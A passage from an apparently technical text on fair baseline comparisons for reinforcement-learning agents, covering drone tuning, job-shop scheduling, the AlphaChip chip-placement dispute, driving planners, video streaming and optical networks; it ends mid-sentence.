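Sliding-mode control moved from last place to first after tuning, so a researcher who had kept the original settings would have dismissed the most accurate controller in the group. Raising the number of candidates to 24 or 48 did not change the ranking on 50 new flights.

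The range of settings searched mattered more. Dao and colleagues had searched a wider range for one sliding-mode gain than for the other parameters. When they restricted that gain to the common range, the controller's error on the new flights rose from 0.128 to 0.228 metres, nearly the same as the 0.231 metres of the feedback controller with an integral term. So twelve trials each could produce either a clear winner or a tie, depending on the range searched.

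All these drone results come from simulation, and geometric control is only one of the methods a practitioner might choose. Kunapuli and colleagues did not test predictive control, which came close to the agent in drone racing and gained much from a preview, so their results don't show whether the agent would beat a well-tuned predictive controller given the same ten points.

### Giving the baselines a setting the agent learned

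Another way to equalise tuning is to copy a setting from the agent to its rivals. Addad (2026), in *Learning in the Tropics*, did this for job-shop scheduling, in which several jobs must each visit every machine in a factory in their own order. The factory repeats the jobs for eight rounds. The penalty grows with the square of how early or late each job finishes, and is three times as large for finishing late as for finishing early.

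The agent chooses which waiting job goes next on each machine and sets a release offset, which determines how long before its due date a job may start. The agent learned its offset during training, while the baselines' offsets were selected from ten values using a separate set of problems. Addad therefore ran every baseline again with the agent's offset, so that any remaining gap would come from the order of the jobs.

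The table shows how much lower the agent's average cost was than the best baseline's. A negative number means the agent's average cost was higher. The "simple" baselines are fixed priority rules, such as taking the job that can start earliest, and a basic planner that looks one round ahead. The stronger planner starts from better candidate schedules and also counts the cost of leaving machines busy for the next round. In the "noisy" settings, each operation could take up to 30 per cent more or less time than planned.

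| Jobs × machines | Best simple, own offset | Best simple, agent's offset | Stronger planner, own offset | Stronger planner, agent's offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3, exact | 24.0% | 26.2% | −0.8% | −1.9% |
| 3 × 3, noisy | 24.2% | 24.1% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| 6 × 4, exact | 54.3% | 51.5% | −29.3% | −37.9% |
| 6 × 4, noisy | 61.5% | 55.1% | −37.0% | −19.5% |
| 10 × 5, exact | 57.1% | 54.7% | −12.9% | −17.7% |
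| 10 × 5, noisy | 52.1% | 53.2% | −13.6% | −19.2% |

The agent kept almost all of its lead over the simple baselines when they used its offsets. The lead was 24 to 55 per cent, compared with 24 to 62 per cent when they used their own. But this is a weak test, because the offset could hardly have explained the lead. A job cannot start a new round until it has finished the last one, and with the agent's learned offsets, the last round usually finished after the date set by the offset, so the offset rarely took effect.

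Copying the agent's setting to a rival method is also different from tuning that method, because the agent learned an offset that suited its own way of ordering jobs and the rival may need a different one. On the noisy 6 × 4 shops, the agent's offset raised the stronger planner's cost by 14.6 per cent, which cut the agent's deficit from 37.0 to 19.5 per cent, so reporting only the shared setting would have understated the agent's deficit.

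The choice of baseline mattered much more than the offset. Against the stronger planner, the agent led only on the noisy 3 × 3 shops and trailed in the other five settings. That lead could be due to chance, and with the shared offset the agent had the lower cost in only 35 per cent of the noisy 3 × 3 problems.

Addad also included a comparison that matched tuning effort more closely than the drone studies did. The agent ranks jobs by a weighted sum of seven features, and most of the priority rules are special cases of this sum with fixed weights. The cross-entropy method, an automatic search, adjusted the same weights and offset using as many simulated episodes as the agent. The agent's cost was 18 to 26 per cent lower than the search's, and the difference was significant in four of the six settings.

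In that comparison, the search alone achieved 71 to 85 per cent of the agent's saving over the best simple baseline in the four larger settings, so most of the saving there came from tuning the weights at all, and reinforcement learning added the rest. On the 3 × 3 shops, the search gained almost nothing, so nearly all of the agent's smaller lead came from reinforcement learning.

The stronger planner needs 7 to 9 milliseconds per round and the agent about 0.05, a difference that would matter in few factories. The agent's speed is more useful inside a planner. When Addad had the agent propose a hundred schedules per round and used the factory model to choose among them, the resulting schedules cost 8 to 34 per cent less than the stronger planner's in five of the six settings, and the combination took about a third of the time.

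## Chip placement: a dispute over objective, inputs and baselines

In job-shop scheduling, an agent beat the simple rules easily but usually lost to a stronger planner. Something similar may have happened in chip design. In 2021 Google researchers reported that an agent could lay out parts of a chip at least as well as human experts, and far faster. Critics have since disputed the agent's reward, its inputs and the strength of the methods it beat.

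### How the agent lays out a chip

Engineers divide a chip into blocks, such as a processor core or a memory controller. A block can contain a few hundred macros, which are large ready-made components, mostly memories. It can also contain millions of standard cells, tiny circuits that each perform a simple logical operation. Macro placement means deciding where the macros go. The cells and wires then have to fit around them. Long wires slow signals and use more power.

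Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, divided each block into a grid and trained an agent to place the macros one at a time, starting with the largest. Software had already grouped the cells into a few thousand clusters. After the last macro, a conventional algorithm positioned these clusters as though springs joined the connected parts. Only then did the agent receive a reward, the negative of

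$$C = W + \gamma D + \lambda K$$

where W stands for wirelength, D for density and K for congestion. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, reconstructed how Google's released code calculates the three terms. For each connection, W takes half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle around the connected parts, and then averages the results after scaling them by the size of the block. D is the average density of the most crowded tenth of the grid. K estimates how much of the wiring capacity the layout uses in the most congested 5 per cent of places.

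C is only a proxy cost. Chip designers care about the finished chip's wire length, power use, area and timing. Commercial design software can take up to 72 hours to calculate these for one layout, and the agent needs tens of thousands of layouts to learn from. Google therefore trained it on C, a formula that can be computed in a fraction of a second.

Engineers measure timing by slack, the time a signal has to spare before the next tick of the chip's clock. A signal with negative slack arrives late. Worst negative slack is the slack of the latest signal, and total negative slack is the sum over all the late ones. The proxy cost includes neither measure.

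### Google's claim and its baselines

Mirhoseini and colleagues pre-trained their agent on 20 blocks of Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), a chip for running AI programs. They then fine-tuned it for up to six hours on each of five new blocks. Their main comparison was with layouts that Google's engineers had spent several months producing for the previous TPU. It also included RePlAce, an academic program that treats components as electric charges repelling one another.

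They scored these layouts with commercial design software, so the metric was close to what a chip team wants. The agent's layouts had smaller worst negative slack than the engineers' on all five blocks, but larger total negative slack on three. The agent's layouts used less power on three blocks and more on two. Their wiring was 2 to 6 per cent shorter on three blocks and about 0.3 per cent longer on the other two. These figures fit the paper's claim of layouts "superior or comparable" to those of humans, and the saving in time was much larger than any of these differences.

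RePlAce did worse, and the researchers judged three of its five layouts unusable. However, they ran it mostly on default settings and without its option for improving timing.

A further comparison used simulated annealing, which improves a layout through random changes. This time the score was the proxy cost's own wirelength and congestion terms. The annealer's layouts had 14.4 per cent higher wirelength and 24.1 per cent higher congestion than the agent's, even though it had used 2,880 CPU-hours against the agent's 1,920. (A CPU-hour is one processor working for an hour, and the researchers counted a graphics processor as ten ordinary ones.)

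The 1,920 hours exclude pre-training, which by the same count used another 19,200 CPU-hours (20 workers running for 48 hours). Dividing those among only the five test blocks would add 3,840 hours to each and put the agent well above the annealer. A company that designs hundreds of blocks could spread the pre-training hours over many more, so whether the agent used less computing depends on how often its owner would reuse it.

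### A stronger annealer

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2025) repeated and extended their first study in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. A journal accepted the final version in December 2025. The team tested a February 2025 release of Google's code, now called AlphaChip, in two main forms. One learned each block from scratch. The other started from the pre-trained agent that Google released in 2024 and trained further on the block.

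They also improved the annealer. Google's version could swap two macros, shift one to a neighbouring position or flip one over. The new version can also move a macro elsewhere and shuffle several at once. Half of its 80 parallel searches start with the macros arranged in a spiral around the edge of the block, and the other half with them packed from one corner. Nine times during a run, the program picks the eight best layouts and copies them to all 80 searches. This technique, called "go with the winners", dates from 1994, long before Google's paper.

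The researchers compared the new annealer on three designs with the one from the first assessment. The new annealer used a quarter as many processors and its proxy cost was up to 26 per cent lower, but on one design its proxy cost was higher.

The main test used three open designs: Ariane with 133 macros, BlackParrot with 220 and MemPool Group with 324. Cheng and colleagues laid out each design in 45, 12 and 7 nanometre manufacturing technologies, for a total of nine cases. The annealer had the lowest proxy cost of any method in all six Ariane and BlackParrot cases, and the agent had the lowest in the three MemPool cases.

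MemPool is the largest design, so the agent may handle large designs better than the annealer does. But the researchers limited the annealer to about 12 hours per design, which allowed only a quarter as many iterations on MemPool as on Ariane, while the agent trained on MemPool for about 90 to 113 hours. A longer annealing run would show whether the agent's advantage came from its method or from the annealer's time limit.

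This is the dispute's fairest test of the method claim, because the agent and the annealer minimised the same proxy cost on the same grid with the same clusters. The agent found worse layouts than the annealer in most cases and used far more computing. On BlackParrot at 45 nanometres, the fine-tuned agent used about 21,500 CPU-hours, again not counting pre-training, and the annealer used 896. At the cloud prices the researchers quote, those runs would cost roughly $2,100 and $36.

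Most of the nine results come from a single run of each method, so Cheng and colleagues also repeated some runs on Ariane at 7 nanometres. The agent trained from scratch had an average proxy cost of 0.949 over nine runs, and the annealer averaged 0.926 over ten, a difference of about five standard errors. The annealer's finished wiring was also 11 per cent shorter. The fine-tuned agent, which the team ran only once, came closer to the annealer, at 0.950 against 0.928.

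### Better timing for the agent, or a bad seed

The agent looks better than the annealer on total negative slack. Cheng and colleagues write that the fine-tuned agent beat the annealer in six of the nine cases, but their table supports at most five, because the annealer has the better figure for BlackParrot at 7 nanometres, Ariane at 12, and MemPool at both 45 and 12.

Even a count of five wins for the agent may be too high. One of them is on Ariane at 7 nanometres, where the agent's total slack was −105 nanoseconds and the annealer's was −141. But the main comparison happened to use the annealer's worst result from ten random seeds, which ranged from −37 to −141 and averaged −94. With a typical seed, the annealer would probably have won that case too.

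Timing varies this much partly because neither method optimises it. In the same repeated runs, the proxy cost varied by only about 1 per cent, while total slack for the agent trained from scratch had a standard deviation of more than half its average. Counting wins on timing from single runs is therefore weak evidence of which method is better.

### One design, two rankings

The choice of metric matters even more when the comparison includes human experts. The table shows all the methods on BlackParrot at 45 nanometres, ordered by proxy cost. Lower is better in every column except slack, where closer to zero is better.

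| Method | Proxy cost | Finished wiring (m) | Total negative slack (ns) | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | −3,013 | 896 |
| Agent, fine-tuned | 0.970 | 33.2 | −1,486 | 21,507 |
| Commercial placer | 1.024 | 23.1 | −356 | 2.6 |
| Agent, from scratch | 1.057 | 47.8 | −1,203 | 19,068 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | −868 | 0.3 |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 | −322 | – |

The human's layout has the worst proxy cost and the best timing, while the annealer's has the best proxy cost and the worst timing. Ranking the methods by total slack instead of proxy cost reverses the order of 13 of the 15 pairs. The human's layout also uses 22 per cent less wire and 2 per cent less power than the fine-tuned agent's.

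The human and the agent reversed rank on total slack whenever the fine-tuned agent finished training. On the two larger designs, the human's layout was better on all the final measures in five of six cases. The experts, from IBM Research, ETH Zurich and the University of California, San Diego, spent less than 12 hours on each design.

Splitting up the gap on BlackParrot shows where the proxy goes wrong. With both weights in the formula set to 0.5, as in these tests, the human's proxy cost is 0.293 higher than the agent's. Density adds 0.202 to the gap and congestion adds 0.104, while wirelength reduces it by 0.012 because the human's layout has shorter wires. Wirelength makes up only 7 per cent of the agent's total cost, so an agent can easily accept longer wires in exchange for a less crowded layout.

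The human's more congested layout does not seem to have caused problems later. At 7 nanometres, where the agent again had the better congestion score, Cheng and colleagues found that the commercial software could finish the wiring for both layouts with few or no rule violations. Reducing congestion further has no practical benefit once the wires fit.

The weights are uncertain. Mirhoseini and colleagues give both as 0.01, while the released code uses 0.5 for congestion and 1.0 for density, and Google engineers advised the critics to use 0.5 for both. If the terms are on the same scale in the paper and the code, the published weights reverse the result on BlackParrot, giving the human's layout a cost of 0.078 and the agent's 0.084. This only rescores finished layouts, and an agent trained with those weights would have produced a different one. Still, the choice of weights can decide which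 method scores better, as with energy and comfort in the heating studies.

### How closely the proxy follows the final measures

To test the proxy more directly, Cheng and colleagues took 30 of the agent's layouts for Ariane at 7 nanometres, all with proxy costs below 1.0, and ran each through the full commercial process. They calculated Kendall's rank correlation, the pair-by-pair score from −1 to 1 that Muslimani and colleagues used to compare a reward with an expert's ranking.

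Proxy cost had a correlation of 0.40 with finished wirelength, 0.32 with power and only 0.09 with total negative slack. A correlation of 0.40 means that the layout with the lower proxy cost also had the shorter wiring in about 70 per cent of pairs. For total negative slack, the figure was about 55 per cent, which is hard to tell from chance with 30 layouts.

In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) had objected to a similar test in the first assessment because it included only layouts with a proxy cost below 0.9 and just one 45-nanometre design. They also pointed out that the correlations were mostly positive, and that machine learning often succeeds with a proxy only weakly related to the real goal.

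Their point about the cut-off is reasonable, since leaving out the bad layouts makes any correlation look weaker. A proxy could be useful for rejecting terrible layouts and still be poor for choosing between good ones. But chip teams have to make that choice, and an agent trained for days mostly produces good layouts. The cut-off is also a harder explanation to apply to the BlackParrot results, where the rankings nearly reverse across a wide range of proxy costs.

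A weak proxy does not undermine the comparison between the agent and the annealer on proxy cost, since that was the objective for both. But with a weak proxy, a chip team cannot use either result to choose which layout to manufacture.

### Starting positions from another tool

The agent begins with an empty grid, but Cheng and colleagues found in their first assessment that Google's code for preparing the task takes an existing position for every component as input and uses these positions to group the cells into clusters. The 2021 paper did not mention this. The positions come from physical synthesis, an earlier design step in which a commercial tool produces a rough layout while it chooses the cells.

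This could be valuable side information. If a commercial tool has already placed related cells close together, clusters based on its layout give the agent some of that information. In the updated assessment, Cadence's macro placer arranges the macros, Cadence's synthesis tool places the cells around them, and Google's code forms clusters from the result. The agent could therefore benefit indirectly from a rival program's layout.

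The annealer uses the same clusters as the agent, so the clusters cannot explain a difference between the two. The human experts and RePlAce received no starting positions. The human's lead on the final measures for BlackParrot is more convincing because the human had less information.

Goldie and colleagues reply that the agent never receives the starting positions and does not place standard cells. They say the code used the positions only to even out cluster sizes. Researchers have run three experiments to measure how much the positions help, and the results conflict.

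In the first assessment, Cheng and colleagues replaced the real positions with useless ones by stacking every component at a single point. On Ariane at 45 nanometres, using the real positions improved the final wirelength by up to 10 per cent. Goldie and colleagues call this experiment contrived, because stacking the components makes the grouping software produce badly formed clusters. The agent might then do worse because of those clusters, even if the real positions had given it no useful information.

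Google avoided this in its own experiment by skipping the step that uses the positions and setting the grouping software to make more even clusters. Without the positions, wirelength on one TPU block fell by 0.8 per cent and total negative slack worsened slightly, from −2.47 to −2.58. Google no longer uses the step in production.

Cheng and colleagues then repeated their experiment with the newer code, on Ariane at 7 nanometres. They trained the agent from scratch for each version, as a fair test of an input requires, and they added a version with no positions at all:

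| Starting positions of the cells | Proxy cost | Finished wiring (m) | Total negative slack (ns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the commercial tool | 0.965 | 1.026 | −184 |
| All in the centre | 0.933 | 0.985 | −79 |
| All in the lower left corner | 0.925 | 0.952 | −113 |
| All in the upper right corner | 0.939 | 0.993 | −83 |
| None | 0.986 | 0.975 | −82 |

The agent with the real positions had the longest wiring and the worst timing, but its run was unlucky. Over the nine repeated runs with real positions, the wiring averaged 1.008 metres and the slack averaged −160 nanoseconds. The agents without real positions did no worse than those averages on the final measures.

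The two more recent experiments therefore suggest that the starting positions contribute little. Both tested only Ariane, the smallest of the three open designs. Nobody has published the same test on BlackParrot or MemPool, which have far more cells and where the grouping could matter more. It was reasonable to suspect the starting positions, but so far they explain much less of the dispute than the objective and the baselines do.

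### Which of Google's objections the update answers

Goldie and colleagues made their main objections to the first assessment, before the update. The most important was that the critics had not pre-trained the agent. They compared this to testing AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, before it had seen a game. In their 2021 results, an agent without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one could produce in six hours.

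The update shows that the objection had merit. On BlackParrot at 45 nanometres, starting from Google's pre-trained agent cut the proxy cost from 1.057 to 0.970 and the length of the finished wiring by 31 per cent. The first assessment therefore probably understated what AlphaChip could do on large designs. But the pre-trained agent still did worse than the annealer in six cases, and on Ariane it took about as long to train as an agent starting from scratch.

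The comparison still doesn't match Google's practice. Google's agent had been pre-trained on TPU blocks and then had to place quite different designs, whereas Google pre-trains on earlier TPUs before placing new ones. Cheng and colleagues tried to imitate Google's practice by pre-training their own agents on altered copies of the target design, with the connections at the edge moved or mirrored. These agents did worse than Google's. But seven altered copies of one design are a poor substitute for 20 different blocks, so the test is weak evidence of how well pre-training would work for a company with a large library of similar chips.

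Goldie and colleagues complained that the first assessment used less computing power than Google had, with 26 programs collecting experience instead of 512 and 8 graphics processors instead of 16. The update used 256 programs but still 8 graphics processors. Cheng and colleagues defend this by citing an earlier Google paper, which recommends the 8-processor set-up and treats extra collecting programs mainly as a way to save time.

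Comparing the critics' results with Google's own gives better evidence. On the only 7-nanometre design Google has made public, a version of Ariane, Google reports a proxy cost equivalent to 0.787 (lower is better). The critics' agents reached 0.772 from scratch and 0.761 with fine-tuning, so a lack of computing can hardly explain their results on this design. The annealer reached 0.750.

Goldie and colleagues also said that the critics had stopped training too early. For the update, Cheng and colleagues doubled the usual length of training and restarted runs that failed, but some still failed. Two runs with the same machine, design and random seed could end differently, with one agent learning and the other not, and this unreliability is itself a drawback for a chip team.

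The update only partly resolves the objection about older technologies. Google works at 7 nanometres and below, where wiring becomes congested sooner, but the first assessment used only 45- and 12-nanometre technologies. The update adds an academic 7-nanometre technology and Google's public Ariane design, including a version four times as large, with 532 macros. On that larger version, the agent trained from scratch failed, and the fine-tuned agent had a proxy cost of 0.707 after 189 hours. The annealer reached a lower proxy cost of 0.693 in ten hours. The enlarged designs lack timing data, so methods can be compared on them only by proxy cost and estimated wirelength.

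Google engineers had also advised the critics to adjust the weights in the proxy cost for older technologies, but the update uses 0.5 for both weights throughout. Better weights might have brought the agent closer to the human on the final measures, though the annealer could have used them too.

Finally, the update tests the method as Google described it in 2021, with some later changes to the code. Goldie and colleagues now recommend a newer program, DREAMPlace, for positioning the cells after the agent places the macros. Cheng and colleagues sensibly left it out of their main tests because they wanted to assess the original claim, but a company choosing a method today would want the comparison to include it.

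### The commercial placer and RePlAce

For such a company, the most natural baseline is the placer that comes with its design software, rather than the annealer or a human working alone. Cadence's placer produced the shortest finished wiring in eight of the nine cases and took at most about two hours per design.

Goldie and colleagues object that Cadence's placer is secret and came out years after their method, so it might have borrowed from their work. The placer has been available since the 2019 versions, before Google's first preprint in 2020. In response to the objection, Cheng and colleagues ran versions 19.1, 20.1 and 21.1 on Ariane at 7 nanometres. Version 19.1 produced wiring 13 per cent shorter than the fine-tuned agent's, but its total negative slack was worse, at −129 nanoseconds against −105.

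The test may favour Cadence, because Cadence's software evaluated every layout and its synthesis tool had prepared the circuit around the macro arrangement from Cadence's own placer. A test with another company's software would show how much this matters.

RePlAce also did better than in Google's paper. Goldie and colleagues say that even the weakened agent in the first assessment beat RePlAce. In the update, which used a newer version, RePlAce produced shorter finished wiring than the fine-tuned agent in six of the nine cases. It took less than an hour per case on a single processor. Kahng helped create RePlAce, so he has an interest in its reputation, as Google's researchers have in AlphaChip's. The critics have published their scripts and data, so others can check the result.

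In May 2020, Google engineers ran their own comparison of the agent with human experts and two leading commercial programs on 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked the layouts on their final measures without knowing which method had produced them, and seven other experts reviewed the rankings. The agent's layouts ranked higher than one program's on 13 blocks, lower on 4 and equal on 3. They ranked higher than the other program's on 15 blocks, lower on 1 and equal on 4.

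This is a well-designed test of the system claim, since practitioners judged real blocks on the measures they cared about. But Google says its licences forbid publishing comparisons with these programs, so outsiders can't check how it configured them. The study also provides no evidence about how a strong annealer would perform.

### Use in real chips

Google's strongest reply may be that it uses the method. Goldie and colleagues list 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p, 25 in the next generation, Trillium, and 7 in Google's Axion processors. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that the agent's layouts had shorter wiring on average than the TPU engineers' layouts in each of these three TPU generations. The chip company MediaTek has extended the method for its own chips.

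Goldie and colleagues reject the suggestion that Google would accept inferior layouts to protect a research paper, and say that the TPU team took a long time to trust the agent. With so much money at stake, Google has good reason to check its layouts carefully. The growing number of blocks laid out by the agent is therefore evidence that the system is useful to Google.

Google's use of the agent in production is weaker evidence for the value of learning itself. When Google first used the agent this way, it improved the finished layouts with simulated annealing, which shortened the wiring by about 1 per cent. A simpler procedure has since replaced that step. More importantly, Google has not published a comparison on its TPU blocks with an annealer as strong as the critics' version. Engineers might have been just as pleased with the annealer's layouts, though the agent could still be worth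 using if it had been trained on enough similar blocks.

In September 2023, *Nature* added a note to the 2021 paper saying that its editors were investigating it. A year later it removed the note and published an addendum in which Google's researchers described the method in more detail. Goldie and colleagues quote an editor's conclusion that there was "little that actually needs correcting". The investigation supports the paper's account of Google's own experiments, but it predates the updated assessment and did not settle how the agent compares with the stronger annealer. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no researchers outside Google who had published a reproduction of the 2021 claims. Goldie and colleagues say that another team at Google reproduced them before the company released the code.

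Researchers have begun to change the objective. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) lists factors in layout quality that the proxy cost omits, including power delivery and the empty margin around each macro. It proposes learning the reward from expert layouts instead of adding a term for each factor. On BlackParrot, such a reward would at least have to rank the human's layout above the agent's. An agent trained on it would also need a new comparison with annealing, because an annealer can optimise a learned objective as easily as a handwritten one.

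## Why beating other learned methods is not enough

Suppose a researcher shows that a new chip-placement agent beats AlphaChip on proxy cost. A chip team would learn little from this result, because simulated annealing also beat AlphaChip in most of the critics' tests. This is a learned-only comparison, in which the new agent is compared only with other learned methods. Such comparisons are common. Three of the twelve drone-tracking papers in the survey described earlier tested no conventional controller. In the autoscaling benchmark, ranking only the six agents would not have shown that a simple rule beat every workable agent on most traffic patterns.

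Anyone who draws a practical conclusion from a learned-only comparison relies on this argument:

1. The new agent performs better than earlier agents.
2. The earlier agents perform at least as well as the methods practitioners use.
3. Therefore, the new agent performs better than the methods practitioners use.

The conclusion follows if "performs better" refers to the same task, inputs and metric throughout. But the researcher's experiment tests only the first premise. Often nobody has tested the second, or the only evidence is an old experiment whose baseline was weak or had a different objective.

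### What the agents have in common

Agents in one line of research usually share a reward and a set of inputs, so comparing them can't measure the effect of anything they share. In the lunch-box shop, suppose an earlier agent costs £45 a day and a new one costs £39.4. Both receive the weather forecast and minimise cost, so the £5.6 difference is good evidence that the new agent learned better. But the comparison doesn't show how much of both agents' performance comes from their shared goal and forecast, or that a spreadsheet formula with the same goal and forecast is cheaper than either, at £38.3 a day.

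The way researchers scale their results can make this worse. Many report a normalised score:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{G_{\text{agent}} - G_{\text{random}}}{G_{\text{ref}} - G_{\text{random}}}$$

Here G is the average return, "random" is a policy that chooses its actions at random, and "ref" is whatever the researcher chose to represent a score of 100. In video-game benchmarks the reference is often a human player. If the reference is an earlier agent, the scale does not include the method practitioners use.

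A shop that ordered a random number of boxes between 0 and 200 would miss demand by about 52 boxes on average, at a cost of £208 a day. Suppose training went badly, so that the earlier agent costs £60 a day and the new one £55. With the earlier agent as the reference, the new agent scores 103, which looks like an improvement on the best known method, but the spreadsheet formula would score 115.

Using the formula as the reference helps less than one might expect. The new agent then scores 90 even though its costs are 44 per cent higher than the formula's, because the random policy is so bad that any sensible policy scores near the top of the scale. Reporting the costs themselves avoids this problem.

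### Driving: a premise that few researchers had tested

A motion planner chooses a self-driving car's path and speed for the next few seconds. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) observed that most work on learned planners compared them only with other learned planners. Researchers commonly justified learning by saying that hand-written rules handle new situations poorly.

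Dauner and colleagues tested that belief in nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of recorded driving. One of their baselines was the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule published in 2000. It follows the centre of the lane and sets the car's acceleration to

$$a\,(1 - x^{\delta} - y^{2})$$

where x is the car's speed divided by its target speed, and y is the gap it should keep divided by the actual gap to the car ahead. The constants a and δ set how strongly it accelerates. On an empty road, y is close to zero and the car stops accelerating when it reaches its target speed. If the gap shrinks to the one it should keep, y equals 1, the bracket becomes negative and the car brakes.

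The table gives scores out of 100 for three published learned planners and two rule-based ones, over 1,118 scenarios of 15 seconds each. The forecasting score measures how well a planner predicts the human driver's path over eight seconds. The driving scores cover collisions, progress, comfort and similar criteria. The driving test has two versions, one where the other cars repeat their recorded movements and one where they react to the planner.

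| Planner | Forecasting | Driving, recorded traffic | Driving, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| IDM (rule-based) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 42 | 93 | 92 |

The old rule drove better than every learned planner. The learned planners had been trained to forecast human driving, and the two that forecast it best drove worst. If the comparison had included only learned planners and scored them on forecasting, the two worst drivers would have ranked first.

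PDM-Closed is Dauner and colleagues' extension of IDM. It combines five target speeds with three positions in the lane, simulates the resulting 15 plans for four seconds and picks the highest-scoring one. Its scoring formula closely resembles nuPlan's, so some of its lead probably comes from having an objective close to the metric. That can't explain IDM's smaller lead of 3 to 5 points over PlanCNN, because IDM doesn't use such a formula. But IDM also controls the reactive traffic, which may favor a planner that drives the same way. Both rule-based planners rely on detailed maps and perfect knowledge of nearby objects. PDM-Closed also cannot change lanes.

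Reinforcement learning has since caught up on this benchmark. The agent in *CarPlanner* (2025) scored 4 points more than PDM-Closed with recorded traffic but slightly less with reactive traffic. *CaRL* (2025) describes an agent that at first came within 1.5 points of the rule-based planners. Its designers then changed the reward to reflect nuPlan's score and doubled the training to a billion samples. The new version scored 93.87 with recorded traffic and 93.12 with reactive traffic, about a point more than PDM-Closed in each. Both methods were by then optimized for nearly the same score, so this comparison comes close to matching objectives.

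The ranking also depends on the simulated traffic, which Dauner and colleagues themselves called unrealistically passive. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced it with a different simulation of how other cars react, rule-based planners scored lower and learned planners scored higher. Rule-based planners have also improved. *RAD-LAD* (2026) presents one that can change its route as it drives and significantly outperforms PDM-Closed. An agent that beat the best rule-based planners of 2023 therefore needs a new comparison.

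### Video streaming: a win under other conditions

The agent Pensieve chooses how much to compress each short piece of a video. Lighter compression gives a better picture, but the video stalls if the larger file arrives late. Researchers had tested Pensieve against conventional methods, but mostly on simulated networks. In its original tests, it beat several of them, including buffer-based control, which chooses based on how many seconds of video the viewer has already downloaded. A researcher whose new agent beat Pensieve could easily have assumed that it would beat buffer-based control too.

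Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020), in *Learning in situ*, checked this with real viewers. They built Puffer, a free website that streams live television, and randomly assigned each session to one of five algorithms without telling the viewer which. The main trial covered 637,189 streams and 13.1 years of viewing:

| Algorithm | Time stalled | Picture quality (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer-based control | 0.19% | 16.56 |
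| Predictive control | 0.22% | 16.61 |
| Predictive control, cautious version | 0.12% | 16.01 |
| Pensieve | 0.17% | 16.26 |
| Fugu | 0.13% | 16.64 |

Pensieve delivered a worse picture than buffer-based control and did not clearly reduce stalling, since the 95 per cent intervals on the stall figures extend 13 to 21 per cent either side. Yan and colleagues' own design, Fugu, did best overall. It is a predictive controller whose neural network estimates how long each piece of video will take to arrive.

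The trial tested reinforcement learning on unequal terms. Pensieve's reward used data per second as a stand-in for picture quality, while the other methods optimised picture quality directly and had data on the quality of every available version. Yan and colleagues could not adapt Pensieve to do the same. However, buffer-based control also delivered more data per second than Pensieve, so the different goals do not fully explain the result. Pensieve improved when retrained on connection records from Puffer, but remained significantly worse than buffer-based control.

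A later agent, Gelato, did succeed on the same website. In *Plume*, Patel, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained it on 40,000 connection records from Puffer, giving extra weight to unusual ones such as slow connections. From October 2022 to October 2023, Gelato spent 81 per cent less time stalled than buffer-based control and had 0.15 dB better picture quality. This supports the system claim on Puffer far better than another win over Pensieve would have, because the result comes from real viewers and the comparison includes the simple method that earlier agents had failed to beat.

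### Fluid equations: weak conventional baselines

Comparing against a conventional method does not help much if that method is a poor one. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed papers that use machine learning to solve equations describing fluids and related systems. This work does not involve reinforcement learning, but it has the same problem. Of 82 papers that compared a learned solver's speed with a standard numerical method's, 76 claimed that the learned solver was better, but McGreivy and Hakim judged that 60 of those 76 had used a weak baseline.

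They applied two rules. Researchers should compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, and they should choose an efficient numerical method. Equal accuracy matters because a numerical solver can run much faster on a coarser grid if the user accepts a less accurate answer. Timing a very accurate solver against a less accurate learned program credits the program with a speedup that the solver could also have achieved on a coarser grid.

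McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. In nine, the new baseline was at least a hundred times faster than the old one, and in seven it beat the learned program. The learned programs still did better in the other three, including the one from the most-cited paper in the review.

McGreivy and Hakim judged that nine of the ten most-cited papers used weak baselines. Later researchers are especially likely to compare their own programs with those from well-known papers, so a weak baseline in one paper can affect conclusions throughout the field. The review covers only papers published before mid-2024, and newer programs would need their own comparisons.

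### Optical networks: an inherited baseline

Research on optical networks shows how this can happen with reinforcement learning. These networks carry data as light through glass fibres. Each new connection needs a route and a block of frequencies that is free on every link along it. If the network can't find both, it has to refuse the connection. A common conventional rule lists a few of the shortest routes and uses the first one that has a free block.

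An agent called DeepRMSA reduced refusals by 20 per cent compared with this rule. Its code was public, and at least eight later papers compared their own agents with DeepRMSA on a similar test. One of these papers reported 55 per cent fewer refusals than DeepRMSA. That paper and others also included conventional rules, but with settings that turned out to be weak.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Resource Allocation in Optical Networks*, Doherty, Matzner and colleagues (2025) recreated the tests from five influential papers, including the DeepRMSA paper. They changed the shortest-route rule to rank routes by number of links instead of distance, since a route with fewer links occupies frequencies in fewer places, and to consider 50 routes instead of 5.

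With both changes, the rule had the fewest refusals in every test but one, often by a factor of ten. In the remaining test, the agent's result was within one standard deviation of the rule's. The agents had improved on one another but had not overtaken a well-configured rule. Doherty and colleagues took the agents' results from the published papers rather than retraining the agents, but they closely reproduced the published results for the original rule, which suggests that their simulations matched the originals.

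Three of the five papers had also inherited an undisclosed detail in DeepRMSA's code. The simulator was supposed to draw the duration of each connection from an exponential distribution, but it redrew any duration longer than twice the mean. If the intended mean is 1, the actual mean is

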